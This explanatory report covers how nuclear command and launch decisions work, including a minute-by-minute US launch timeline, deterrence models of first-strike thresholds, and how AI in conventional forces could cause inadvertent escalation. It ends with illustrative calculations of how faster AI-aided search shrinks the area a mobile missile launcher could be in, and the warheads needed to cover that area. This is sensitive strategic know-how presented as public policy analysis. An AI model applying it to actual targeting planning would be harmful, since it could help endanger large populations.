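# Military AI, nuclear command and strategic stability

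## How nuclear command works and what strategic stability means

Military AI is software that does military tasks that used to need human perception or judgment, such as finding a vehicle in drone video, ranking threats or drafting a plan of attack. Most of it serves conventional (non-nuclear) forces. Nuclear command is the system through which a country's leaders control its nuclear weapons, which nine countries have. The two subjects overlap because some of the satellites, networks and intelligence staffs that serve conventional forces also inform the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

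Analysts disagree about how AI in those shared systems affects the risk of nuclear war. Better sensing could expose a false alarm sooner, but faster analysis could rush a leader into a decision or pass an unnoticed error up the chain of command. Developers also need data to train and test AI, but governments guard information about nuclear weapons and command more closely than other military information.

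### Nuclear and conventional command

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, including the decision to use them. In the United States, only the president has that authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, neither the military nor Congress can overrule a presidential order to use nuclear weapons, though officers have a duty to obey only if the order is legal. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, software and command posts that make NC2 possible. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means.

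The US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network is an accumulation of separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 systems and a budget forecast of $154 billion to maintain and modernize them from 2025 through 2034. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes what they must achieve as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after an attack has wrecked part of the network, and must never work otherwise. These requirements conflict because a lock that stops an unauthorized launch can also delay an authorized one.

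Conventional command and control comprises the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct non-nuclear forces. Authority is delegated down the ranks, so an officer in charge of an air-defense battery can fire at an incoming missile without asking the head of state. Conventional and nuclear command also differ in how much error they tolerate. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 rulebook on missile warning from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. Under the rulebook, regional commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster ones because they face missiles with short flight times. For warning of an attack on the United States itself, the rulebook allows "little room for error".

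Yet both kinds of warning start from the same satellites. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes a US government audit which found that most NC3 systems support conventional as well as nuclear missions. Specialists use the term "entanglement" for this sharing of sensors, networks, bases or missiles. An engineer who improves a shared sensor for conventional users may therefore also change what nuclear decision-makers see.

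### From detection to launch

The possibility of a large surprise missile attack by Russia shaped the American system. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed how the US side would use that time. The table is based on his account.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
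|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that an attack is under way: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
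| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a decision and proves their identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's war room writes and transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, set the targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35 to 40 | US submarines begin to launch |

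The satellites send their data to several command centers at once, including STRATCOM and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organization. Staff there have to distinguish a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, judge whether the missile threatens anyone they protect, and pass on the result. According to the STRATCOM rulebook that Hayes analyzes, operators can adjust the rate of mistaken reports but never bring it to zero. None of the sensors can tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one.

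The main safeguard against error at this stage is "dual phenomenology", the rule that two independent sources relying on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, must both contribute to the assessment. The radars have a range of about 3,000 miles, and Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, estimates that they would detect a long-range missile about ten minutes after launch. The first call to the president, and most or all of the first briefing, would therefore rest on satellite data and any other intelligence available. A president in a hurry could decide before any radar data arrived.

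The call begins as an emergency conference, in which officers and advisers work out what is happening. It becomes a formal decision conference once the president wants to discuss nuclear options. Those options are in a book that a military aide carries in a briefcase near the president at all times. Planners simplified the book after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick choice. STRATCOM can draft a new option during a crisis if it involves few weapons, but would not have time to draft one for hundreds.

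The president would have seven minutes to deliberate in Blair's reconstruction. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. These are outsiders' calculations and they disagree about how long the other steps take, but none of them leaves time for much more than choosing from the prepared list. A missile from a submarine near the US coast might arrive in about 15 minutes. On Blair's figures, the steps before deliberation take ten minutes and the steps between decision and first launch take another five, so the president would have no time to deliberate.

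The launch follows quickly after the decision. The launch order is about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes. Crews check its authentication codes against codes from a locked safe. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three refused. Knight-Boyle estimates that land-based missiles launch about two minutes after the order and submarine missiles about 15 minutes after it. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, give two and 12 minutes. Nobody can recall a missile in flight.

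Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons on evidence of an incoming attack, before it arrives. The table shows one example. US officials usually say "launch under attack" for much the same option. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* points out that the president may instead "ride out" the attack and respond later with the forces that survive. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the United States need not rely on prompt launch. The pressure to launch quickly comes from the land-based missiles, which a president must either fire or risk losing because they sit in silos at known locations. Critics want to remove the prompt option because warning systems have produced false alarms. Its defenders reply that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack.

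### Russia and China

Much less is public about the other two large nuclear powers. According to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, nuclear use in Russia requires coordination with the defense minister and the chief of the general staff, whereas an American president can order it alone. A separate directorate of the defense ministry holds the warheads. Russia also has Perimeter, a backup system for retaliating if an attack kills the leadership. Blair (2007) wrote that both Russia and the United States had for decades geared their forces and warning networks to launch on warning.

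*Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) describes how China built its NC3 mainly around land-based missiles. China also has less Cold War hardware to replace. Logan and Saunders, two American specialists on the Chinese military, find that China now has the early-warning sensors, short-notice missiles and command structure needed to process a warning and send an order under a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture, but they do not think it has adopted that posture yet. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* raises the concern that Chinese efforts to react faster and fuse data from several sensors weaken the two-source check. If software merges satellite and radar data into one track before an officer sees either, the officer may not notice when they disagree.

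### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Suppose two rivals each keep missile submarines at sea that the other cannot find. Neither could disarm the other by attacking, so neither gains from going first, and neither needs hundreds of extra missiles to be able to retaliate. American officials mostly use the term in this narrow sense, Russian officials also use it for the absence of war in general, and Chinese officials have at times denied that it applies to a country with a much smaller arsenal.

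The submarines are valuable because they provide a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, threaten that ability. A strike on Russian missile silos would be an example. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, told Knight-Boyle in an interview that if an American war plan included such silos, planners might add any new ones Russia built to the target list and would remove any it dismantled.

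Crisis stability depends on how tempted each side is to strike first during a crisis. It is weak when each side believes its weapons may not survive the next hour. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the US East Coast, where their missiles would have had a very short flight, and the United States raised the alert level of nuclear forces. Neither side fired, but each such precaution also looks to the other side like preparation for an attack, and that side may then take precautions of its own.

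Arms-race stability is the same concern over a period of years. It exists when no state feels it must build more weapons to avoid a disadvantage in a future crisis. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials then said Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits, including 1,550 warheads, for as long as the United States did. With no treaty in force, that restraint lasts only while each government believes the other is also keeping to the limits.

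### Where AI could enter the path of a warning

"AI" covers software of very different kinds, and they would touch the path at different points.

A classifier assigns a label to sensor data, such as rocket plume or sunlight, fuel truck or missile launcher. It is used at the detection stage, in the first four minutes and again when radar data arrives. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), missile early warning already relies on rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory, which human operators then validate. Engineers wrote those rules, the same input always yields the same output, and mistakes can be traced. Newer classifiers use deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns its own criteria from examples. They handle complicated patterns better, but it is harder to know why they assigned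 a label. They also need examples to learn from, and there are none from real nuclear attacks.

A decision-support system summarizes information, ranks threats or proposes options to a human who decides. It fits into minutes 4 to 17, when officers assess the warning and brief the president. NORAD's Pathfinder, one such tool, combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. Saltini and colleagues expect warning and decision support to be the main uses of AI in NC3, followed by updating target lists. A second sensor can contradict a wrong label from the first, but someone reading a summary that leaves out the contradiction has no reason to question it. The seven-minute limit makes this worse, as does automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence.

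Language models that act as agents are the newest kind. A language model learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. As an agent, it receives a goal and access to tools such as databases, then chooses and carries out steps toward that goal. No public evidence shows that one is used during the half hour covered by the table. Shanahan worries about their use in the days before it. An intelligence analyst might use a model to summarize reports on a rival's troop movements, the summary might go into a broader assessment, and leaders might read that assessment without knowing that AI had shaped it. This could affect how officers judge a warning of attack, because they interpret an ambiguous signal partly by what they already believe. They would alert the president more readily if the country were already in a crisis.

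Analysts disagree about how much of this has happened. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3, while Saltini and colleagues had judged two months earlier that advanced AI was very probably being integrated. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since some writers count decades-old rule-based software as AI and others do not. The evidence that advanced AI is being integrated is also thin. Saltini and colleagues point to work by OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear weapons laboratories, but those laboratories research weapons and do not run the warning network. STRATCOM has said publicly that it wants AI to speed up decision-making, with a human still making the nuclear decision.

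### Why direct evidence is missing

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, and no leader has ever launched on warning, so there are no outcomes to compare, with or without AI. Much of the other evidence is secret. Armed forces do test parts of the system. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that treats NC3 as testable and quantifies the reliability of command procedures. But a peacetime test cannot reproduce the fear and confusion of a real attack, and Shanahan notes that no existing model or simulation captures the whole enterprise in a crisis.

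Researchers rely on indirect evidence about how AI would affect nuclear decisions. Deterrence theory works out what a state would have reason to do, given assumptions about what its leaders want and believe. Calculations can show whether a sensor network could find a hidden missile launcher, but only if the inputs are right, and many of them are secret. Past false alarms provide the closest evidence, since crews faced real warnings, but there are few cases and most predate modern AI. Wargames and survey experiments show how people respond to invented crises, with no lives at stake. Other researchers give similar crises to language models, which reveals how those models behave but much less about how a president would. AI systems now used in conventional forces can be observed in combat, but the stakes and time limits differ from those of nuclear command. Laws and public commitments record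 what governments have promised, but outsiders have little ability to check whether NC3 practice matches.

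## Deterrence theory: how AI in conventional forces could lead to nuclear use

### Fear of a surprise attack

Two people who both want to avoid a fight can still end up in one. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) gives the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may suspect that the other is about to fire, and shoot first to save himself.

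Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, asked whether two calculating governments could fall into the same trap. In his simplest model, each side gives peace a value of 1 and simultaneous attack a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. Each side also has a probability *P* of attacking without good reason, perhaps through irrationality or an accident. If *h* is 0.5 and *P* is 20% for both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If *P* rises to 80% for both, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

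In general, both sides wait as long as *P* is below 1 − *h* for each of them. In this model, the danger jumps at that threshold instead of growing gradually. Each side's worry about the other's worry adds no danger below the threshold, and war is certain above it.

When two sides rely on imperfect warning systems, each side's fear can increase the other's. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and with given equipment, officers who reduce one kind of error increase the other. A government that grows more afraid will accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival notices and lowers its own standard of evidence. Schelling showed that this process stabilizes if each side reacts weakly to the other's changes and keeps escalating if they react strongly.

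### A threshold for striking first

Schelling's threshold depends on what a government expects from going first. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave a version that is easier to work with. Daniel Ellsberg was then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. His "critical risk" is the probability of being attacked at which a government would be indifferent between striking first and waiting:

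critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) ÷ (value of no war − value of suffering the first strike)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government that waits loses 100 if its rival attacks and nothing if it doesn't. If the government strikes first, it loses 60, because the rival retaliates with its surviving weapons. A government that puts the chance of attack at 40% expects to lose 40 by waiting and 60 by striking, so it waits. It expects to lose less by striking first only if it puts the chance of attack above 60%.

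Now suppose AI helps this government find more of the rival's missiles. The rival would have fewer left to retaliate with, so the government's loss from striking first falls to 30 and the threshold falls to 30%. If the government still puts the chance of attack at 40%, it would now do better to strike first, although the rival has done nothing new.

The rival's threshold may fall too, even if it has no AI. Its weapons are now easier to destroy, so it might lose 150 rather than 100 if it waits and is struck first. If it would still lose 60 by striking first, its threshold drops from 60% to 40%. Ellsberg saw the same effect in a Cold War proposal to put American missiles in fixed, unprotected positions in Europe. The missiles would have added a good deal to an American first strike but little to retaliation, because a surprise attack could easily have destroyed them. He concluded that they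 would lower the threshold on both sides.

An ambiguous event can also raise a government's estimate of the danger above the threshold at which it would strike. Suppose a government fighting a conventional war puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 10%, and then a missile destroys one of its early-warning radars. The government believes there is a 90% chance that a rival preparing a nuclear attack would destroy the radar, and a 20% chance that a rival fighting only a conventional war would do so. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, its estimate rises to 33%. The government would then strike if its threshold were 30%, but not if it were 60%.

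Real thresholds may be much higher than these. If a rival has several missile submarines that nobody can find, the loss from striking first might be 95 rather than 60, and the threshold would be 95%. Better AI that reduced the loss from 95 to 90 would make little difference. How much AI can change the threshold depends on whether it can find hidden forces, which has to be calculated rather than settled by theory.

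The model also leaves out a lot, and Ellsberg himself called his framework, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions". It includes only two choices, although a government could also put its bombers in the air, send submarines to sea or telephone its rival. It gives no value to information that might arrive during ten minutes of waiting. It assumes that leaders know their losses, but they might doubt an officer who told them that software had located 95% of the enemy's launchers. It ignores unauthorized launches and any reluctance to kill millions of people beyond what its numbers capture.

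### Conventional attacks on shared systems

Schelling and Ellsberg wrote mainly about deliberate nuclear attack. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) examined how a conventional war could push leaders toward nuclear decisions they had not intended. His case was NATO's northern flank, where Western navies planned to fight close to the home waters of Soviet missile submarines. A NATO captain hunting Soviet attack submarines might also sink a missile submarine. Soviet leaders would see their second-strike capability shrinking, even though NATO would regard the sinking as progress in a conventional campaign.

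Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act causes escalation, although the side that took it did not expect anyone to see it as escalatory. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or an unauthorized act. An AI targeting system can therefore contribute to inadvertent escalation even when it works as its designers intended.

James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy specialist, extended the argument from weapons to sensors and communications in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). He described two ways in which a conventional attack on these shared systems could lead to nuclear use. In "misinterpreted warning", the victim believes the attacker is blinding it to prepare for a nuclear strike. In the "damage-limitation window", the victim may understand that the attack was conventional, but fears that it will soon lose the ability to limit damage from a later nuclear strike.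 Missile defenses, for example, need warning sensors to direct their search for incoming missiles. The victim might therefore attack the rival's nuclear forces while it still can.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) applies this reasoning to AI that has no direct connection to nuclear weapons. Besides the shared American warning satellites, it cites Russia's Iskander launchers, which can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite system that serves both kinds of forces could lead the victim to respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

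Software might search satellite images and radio signals for anything that helps the enemy fire at ships, and find a radar. A commander might then approve a strike on it for that reason. If the same radar also watches for ballistic missiles, its loss would leave the victim unable to detect missiles coming from one direction. The victim's warning officers would see that the radar was gone without knowing why the commander chose it, and they would know that a nuclear attack might begin this way.

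Missile launchers raise a similar problem. A classifier may correctly label a vehicle as an Iskander launcher, but an image of the outside does not show whether the warhead is conventional or nuclear. The attacker may believe it has destroyed a conventional weapon when Russia has lost a nuclear one. The more launchers AI finds, the more often commanders will have to decide whether to strike one that may be carrying a nuclear warhead.

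In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, describes a case with even less human involvement, in which an AI has authority to attack satellites that provide targeting data for conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, the side that loses them could see the attack as a strategic threat, even though no one has put AI into nuclear command.

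Under some nuclear policies, a government might correctly recognize an attack as conventional and still consider a nuclear response. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States said in 2018 that it would consider nuclear retaliation for "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Russia's 2024 doctrine includes an assessment of harm to critically important state or military infrastructure. Publishing such a policy may also deter the attack, since the other side knows what it is risking.

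AI might not make this mechanism worse, for two reasons. Planners could use the same software to identify and avoid shared systems, provided they know which systems are shared and are willing to give up the military advantage of striking them. Strikes on radars also become weaker evidence of a nuclear attack as they become more common in conventional war. In the invented example, if a rival fighting only a conventional war would destroy the radar five times in ten instead of two, losing the radar raises the estimate to 17% rather than 33%. But officers would have to know that such strikes had become routine, and early in a war they might have little experience to judge by.

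### Less time to think

AI can shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. An opponent that takes an hour to move its ships or launchers may lose them to an attacker that can find and strike them in ten minutes, so it has a reason to automate its own response. Once both sides have automated, units may exchange several rounds of fire before political leaders understand the first. Leaders then have less time to find out whether a strike was deliberate or to offer a ceasefire.

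Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the need to fight at machine speed, together with automation bias, could increase the risk of unintended escalation. The two problems reinforce each other because an officer with less time has less chance to check a system's recommendation. SIPRI adds that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker toward acting.

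In *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines* (2022), James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, connected this to Posen's older account of the fog of war. Commanders in any war have incomplete and contradictory information. AI could help them sort it, but it could also quickly give them a wrong answer with high confidence, or spread false information from an opponent. Faster processing reduces uncertainty only if the output is right often enough to justify acting on it.

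A conventional war sped up by AI would change what leaders believed before the first nuclear warning arrived, even though a Russian missile would still take half an hour to reach the United States. A leader who had spent the previous day unable to keep up with losses of radars and satellites might enter the warning conference already expecting a nuclear attack.

Neighboring countries have less time to assess an attack. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during India's strikes in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong reason to use AI to speed up its response. But a system that classifies the missile within five seconds helps only if leaders use the remaining time to check the classification, and a government that expects to lose its weapons may use that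 time to launch them instead.

### Fear of a rival's AI

A government may also change its nuclear forces because it fears what a rival's AI can do. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study of this problem, drew on workshops with experts. Its two main examples were AI that finds and tracks nuclear forces and AI that serves as a trusted adviser on whether to escalate. The study concluded that AI could weaken strategic stability by 2040 even with modest technical progress, partly because of what adversaries believe AI can do.

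A government may suspect that its rival's software can track its mobile missile launchers, but it cannot see the software or measure how well it works. It wastes money if it takes precautions against software that does not work, but it may lose its second-strike capability if it takes none and the software works. A cautious government therefore has reason to prepare for the worst, and it has three main ways to do so.

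A state can disperse its weapons, for instance by driving launchers out of their bases or sending more submarines to sea. Dispersal makes the weapons harder to destroy, but during a crisis it looks like preparation for an attack. It also takes them away from their most secure sites.

A government that fears losing contact with its forces may delegate launch authority, allowing officers to fire under specified conditions if headquarters is destroyed. This makes retaliation more certain, but more people could then start a nuclear war on bad information. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued that governments are also more likely to accept risky automation, including automated retaliation in the extreme case, when they doubt their second-strike capability.

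The state can also adopt launch on warning. Its rival then faces a greater chance of a mistaken launch and may lower its own standard of evidence for launching. Schelling described this process with warning systems.

Some analysts already recommend or expect such changes. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that argued for putting missiles on road-mobile launchers because AI and better sensors might expose submarines. They also cite work from Tsinghua University in Beijing on Chinese and Russian worries about the United States tracking mobile launchers. India's plan for 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites (SIPRI 2024) could give Pakistan similar reasons to worry.

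These examples show that specialists find the argument persuasive, but not that AI caused any government to change its posture. Su and colleagues note that American officials see China's new missile silos as a sign that it may be moving toward launch on warning, but that nobody has yet linked AI directly to these efforts. Ordinary satellites, accurate conventional missiles and American missile defenses would give China reasons to protect its forces even without AI.

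Not all of these precautions are destabilizing. Ellsberg recommended mobile missiles, submarines and hardened shelters because they protect the ability to retaliate without adding much to a first strike. A larger force can help for the same reason. In Schelling's example, a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. Building the larger force may worsen an arms race while making a surprise attack less attractive, so a step that improves crisis stability can reduce arms-race stability.

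### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

The case for AI as a stabilizing influence uses the same theory. If fear of attack makes leaders strike first, anything that correctly reduces that fear makes them less likely to do so. Anything that protects vulnerable forces would also give leaders less reason to hurry.

Better warning would help most directly. The governments Schelling described had to choose between missing attacks and suffering false alarms because their equipment was imperfect. A classifier that separated rocket plumes from sunlight more accurately could reduce both errors. Geist and Lohn reported the view that AI might eventually make fewer mistakes than the people it replaced, and would then be stabilizing even though still fallible.

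Faster processing could also give leaders more time. In Blair's timeline, ten minutes pass before the president starts deliberating, which leaves seven minutes to decide. If software cut those ten minutes to six, the president would have eleven. Officers could use some of the added time to wait for radar data, which might expose a satellite error before anyone had to decide.

AI could give leaders a clearer picture of an opponent's intentions. In the earlier example, a government's estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack rose to 33% after it lost a radar. AI-assisted analysis of satellite images might then show the rival's mobile launchers in their garrisons and most of its missile submarines in port. If the government would expect to see this in two cases out of ten before a nuclear attack and in nine out of ten otherwise, its estimate would fall back to 10%. A rival that does not intend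 to attack benefits from letting its opponent see such images.

More resilient communications would reduce the pressure to launch early. Software that rerouted messages around damaged links could make a retaliatory order more likely to arrive after an attack. Leaders would then have less reason to delegate authority or to fire before warheads landed. Their rival would also expect more certain retaliation. If that raised the rival's loss from striking first from 60 to 90, its threshold in the invented example would rise from 60% to 90%.

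*Just Like Yesterday? (2023)*, a review of four books on nuclear competition, treats the possibility of inadvertent escalation as a brake on war between countries that can destroy each other. Leaders who know that a conventional war might run out of control have a strong reason not to start one. On this view, AI that made such a war less predictable could make it less likely to begin, although it would make it more dangerous if it did. The restraint also works only on leaders who recognize the risk, and a leader who trusts software to keep a conventional campaign limited may feel it less.

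Shanahan accepts several of these benefits and adds others, including better monitoring of arms-control agreements and safer warheads. But he thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits. This is an experienced officer's judgment about likely uses and does not follow from the theory alone. A country that used AI for monitoring and communications but did not shorten its decision times would get most of the benefits he lists without the acceleration that worries him.

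Several tools that could stabilize deterrence also help an attacker. Images that reassure a rival by showing launchers in their garrisons also show where to strike them. Schelling found that even a purely defensive improvement, such as a better warning system, might leave a government with more false alarms, because the government could respond by setting the system to catch even more possible attacks. He also suggested that a richer country might benefit from paying to improve its rival's warning system, since this would reduce the chance of the rival attacking by mistake without giving either side a new way to attack.

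### Judging one application at a time

Lin's answer to these competing arguments is to assess each use of AI separately. He objects to treating "AI and nuclear weapons" as a single question when the same phrase covers autocomplete in a word processor and advice on whether to launch. He gives six conditions that make an application less risky:

- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- commercial developers are working on something similar;
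- people have enough time to review the output;
- there is a clear correct answer against which to test it;
- the rest of the system can continue without the AI;
- there is an independent way to limit the damage from a failure.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on this list. Airlines and factories use similar tools, engineers can inspect the part, and a wrong prediction usually only wastes some money. Using software to choose targets in advance is more serious, but planners have time to examine each choice. They don't have that time if the software chooses targets during an attack. Software that judges whether a rival intends to attack does worst, because the stakes are enormous and nobody can check its answer in time.

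The six conditions have no common unit, so Lin does not add them into a score. The more of them an application meets, the stronger the case for using it. Applications that meet nearly all or very few of the conditions are easy to judge, but those in between are harder. For example, AI that combines satellite and radar data might meet the separability condition, if officers can still see the original data, but fail the time condition.

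Lin also argues that the same software can be more or less dangerous depending on a country's nuclear posture. A mistaken warning matters less to a country whose nuclear weapons are all on hidden submarines than to one with missiles in silos. Removing the silo missiles would therefore make the same software less dangerous, but it would also give up whatever military value they have.

His conditions help a government restrain its own use of AI. They protect it much less from a rival that uses AI to search for its submarines, because the rival decides whether to do so. A government facing such a rival has to decide how much to trust its own estimate of what the rival can find.

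### Which claims need facts

Some of the claims above follow logically from their premises. If AI reduces a government's expected loss from striking first and nothing else changes, its threshold for striking first must fall. If a strike on a radar is more likely before a nuclear attack than during an ordinary conventional war, losing a radar must raise a rational estimate of the risk of nuclear attack. But these deductions give only the direction of each effect, and evidence is needed to estimate its size and to establish whether the premises hold.

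| Claim | Premise it needs | Facts that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes a first strike more tempting | Leaders believe fewer enemy weapons would survive | How many hidden weapons AI can find, and how many survivors are enough to deter |
| Attacks on shared systems look like preparation for nuclear war | Such attacks are more common before nuclear use than in conventional war | How often AI-assisted targeting selects these systems, and how officers interpret the loss |
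| Faster conventional operations leave leaders less time | Armed forces use the speed to act sooner | Whether staffs use the minutes saved for action or for checking |
| Fear of AI leads to riskier nuclear postures | Governments doubt that their forces would survive | Which governments changed posture, and whether AI was the reason |
| Better warning prevents mistaken launches | Governments do not offset the improvement with more sensitive settings | How often the systems err in rare and unfamiliar situations |

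## Calculations of whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces

Second-strike capability depends largely on weapons that an attacker cannot find. Russia and China move some missiles between hiding places on heavy trucks. Russia, China and the United States also keep missiles on submarines. Mutual assured destruction exists when two rivals both have second-strike capability. AI could end it if it helped one rival find nearly all of the other's hidden weapons at the same moment.

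*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Governments had long protected their weapons by hardening or hiding them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, thought that accurate missiles could now destroy hardened silos and that better remote sensing could expose hidden launchers. They advised the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Their claim about accuracy is easier to check than their claim about sensing, since an air force can test a missile against a fixed point. The Belfer Center's policy brief based on the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, still treats finding mobile forces as a major challenge.

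### How AI could help a search

No single sensor can follow a launcher all day. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but each one passes overhead only at intervals. Radio receivers can locate a transmission, although *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, 2015) cites reports that one American satellite system can place the source only within an area several kilometers in size. Launchers also travel with other vehicles. The paper describes a Soviet mobile missile moving with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply truck with a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle, any of which might use a radio.

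Fusion software would combine these clues. A radio intercept narrows down which part of a satellite image to examine, a classifier picks out vehicles of the right size and shape there, and records of earlier patrols suggest which roads to check next. Photographs of launchers on parade in Beijing could help train the classifier. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more of this data than its analysts can process. In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubted that AI would end mutual assured destruction.

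Combining sensors helps most when their errors are unrelated. If two such sensors each misidentify an ordinary truck as a launcher one time in 100, both will misidentify the same truck about one time in 10,000. But a decoy with a launcher's shape and radio could cause both to err at once.

### Mobile launchers

A sighting goes out of date quickly. A launcher driving at 50 km/h covers 8.3 kilometers in ten minutes, so if the terrain allows it to go in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 220 square kilometers. After an hour the circle covers about 7,900. The area grows with the square of the delay:

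area = π × (speed × time)²

The delay includes the attacking missile's flight time. Suppose an attacker takes 30 minutes to recognize a launcher in an image, decide to fire, and aim, and the missile then flies for 15 minutes. By the time the missile arrives, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 4,400 square kilometers. If AI cut the 30 minutes to 10, the area would shrink to about 1,400 square kilometers. Even if those steps took no time, the area would still be about 490 square kilometers, because the launcher can keep driving while the missile is in the air.

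An attacker that knows only the area a launcher is in has to cover all of it with nuclear explosions. Suppose, for illustration, that one warhead wrecks any launcher within three kilometers. Covering the ten-minute circle then takes at least eight warheads, and covering the one-hour circle takes about 280. For 50 launchers, the totals are at least 400 warheads with the ten-minute circle and about 14,000 with the one-hour circle. New START allowed each side 1,550, so a faster search could make it possible to plan an attack that would otherwise be impossible.

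Real launchers can reach fewer places than the circle covers. Russia's SS-25 weighs more than 100 tons and would struggle to leave the road. On a road with no junctions, it would be somewhere on a 17-kilometer stretch after ten minutes and a 100-kilometer stretch after an hour.

Published estimates differ on whether anyone could keep track of launchers on this scale. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Lieber and Press presumed that satellite passes every 24 minutes, combined with drones and other aircraft, could track launchers in real time despite concealment and deception. A launcher can drive 20 kilometers in 24 minutes, so tracking it between passes depends heavily on the aircraft. Long and Green thought that stealth drones could track launchers over countries with limited air defenses, such as North Korea, and might find routes into parts of China. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*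 (2020), from the American think tank FPRI, also argues that the ability to attack mobile nuclear forces is growing.

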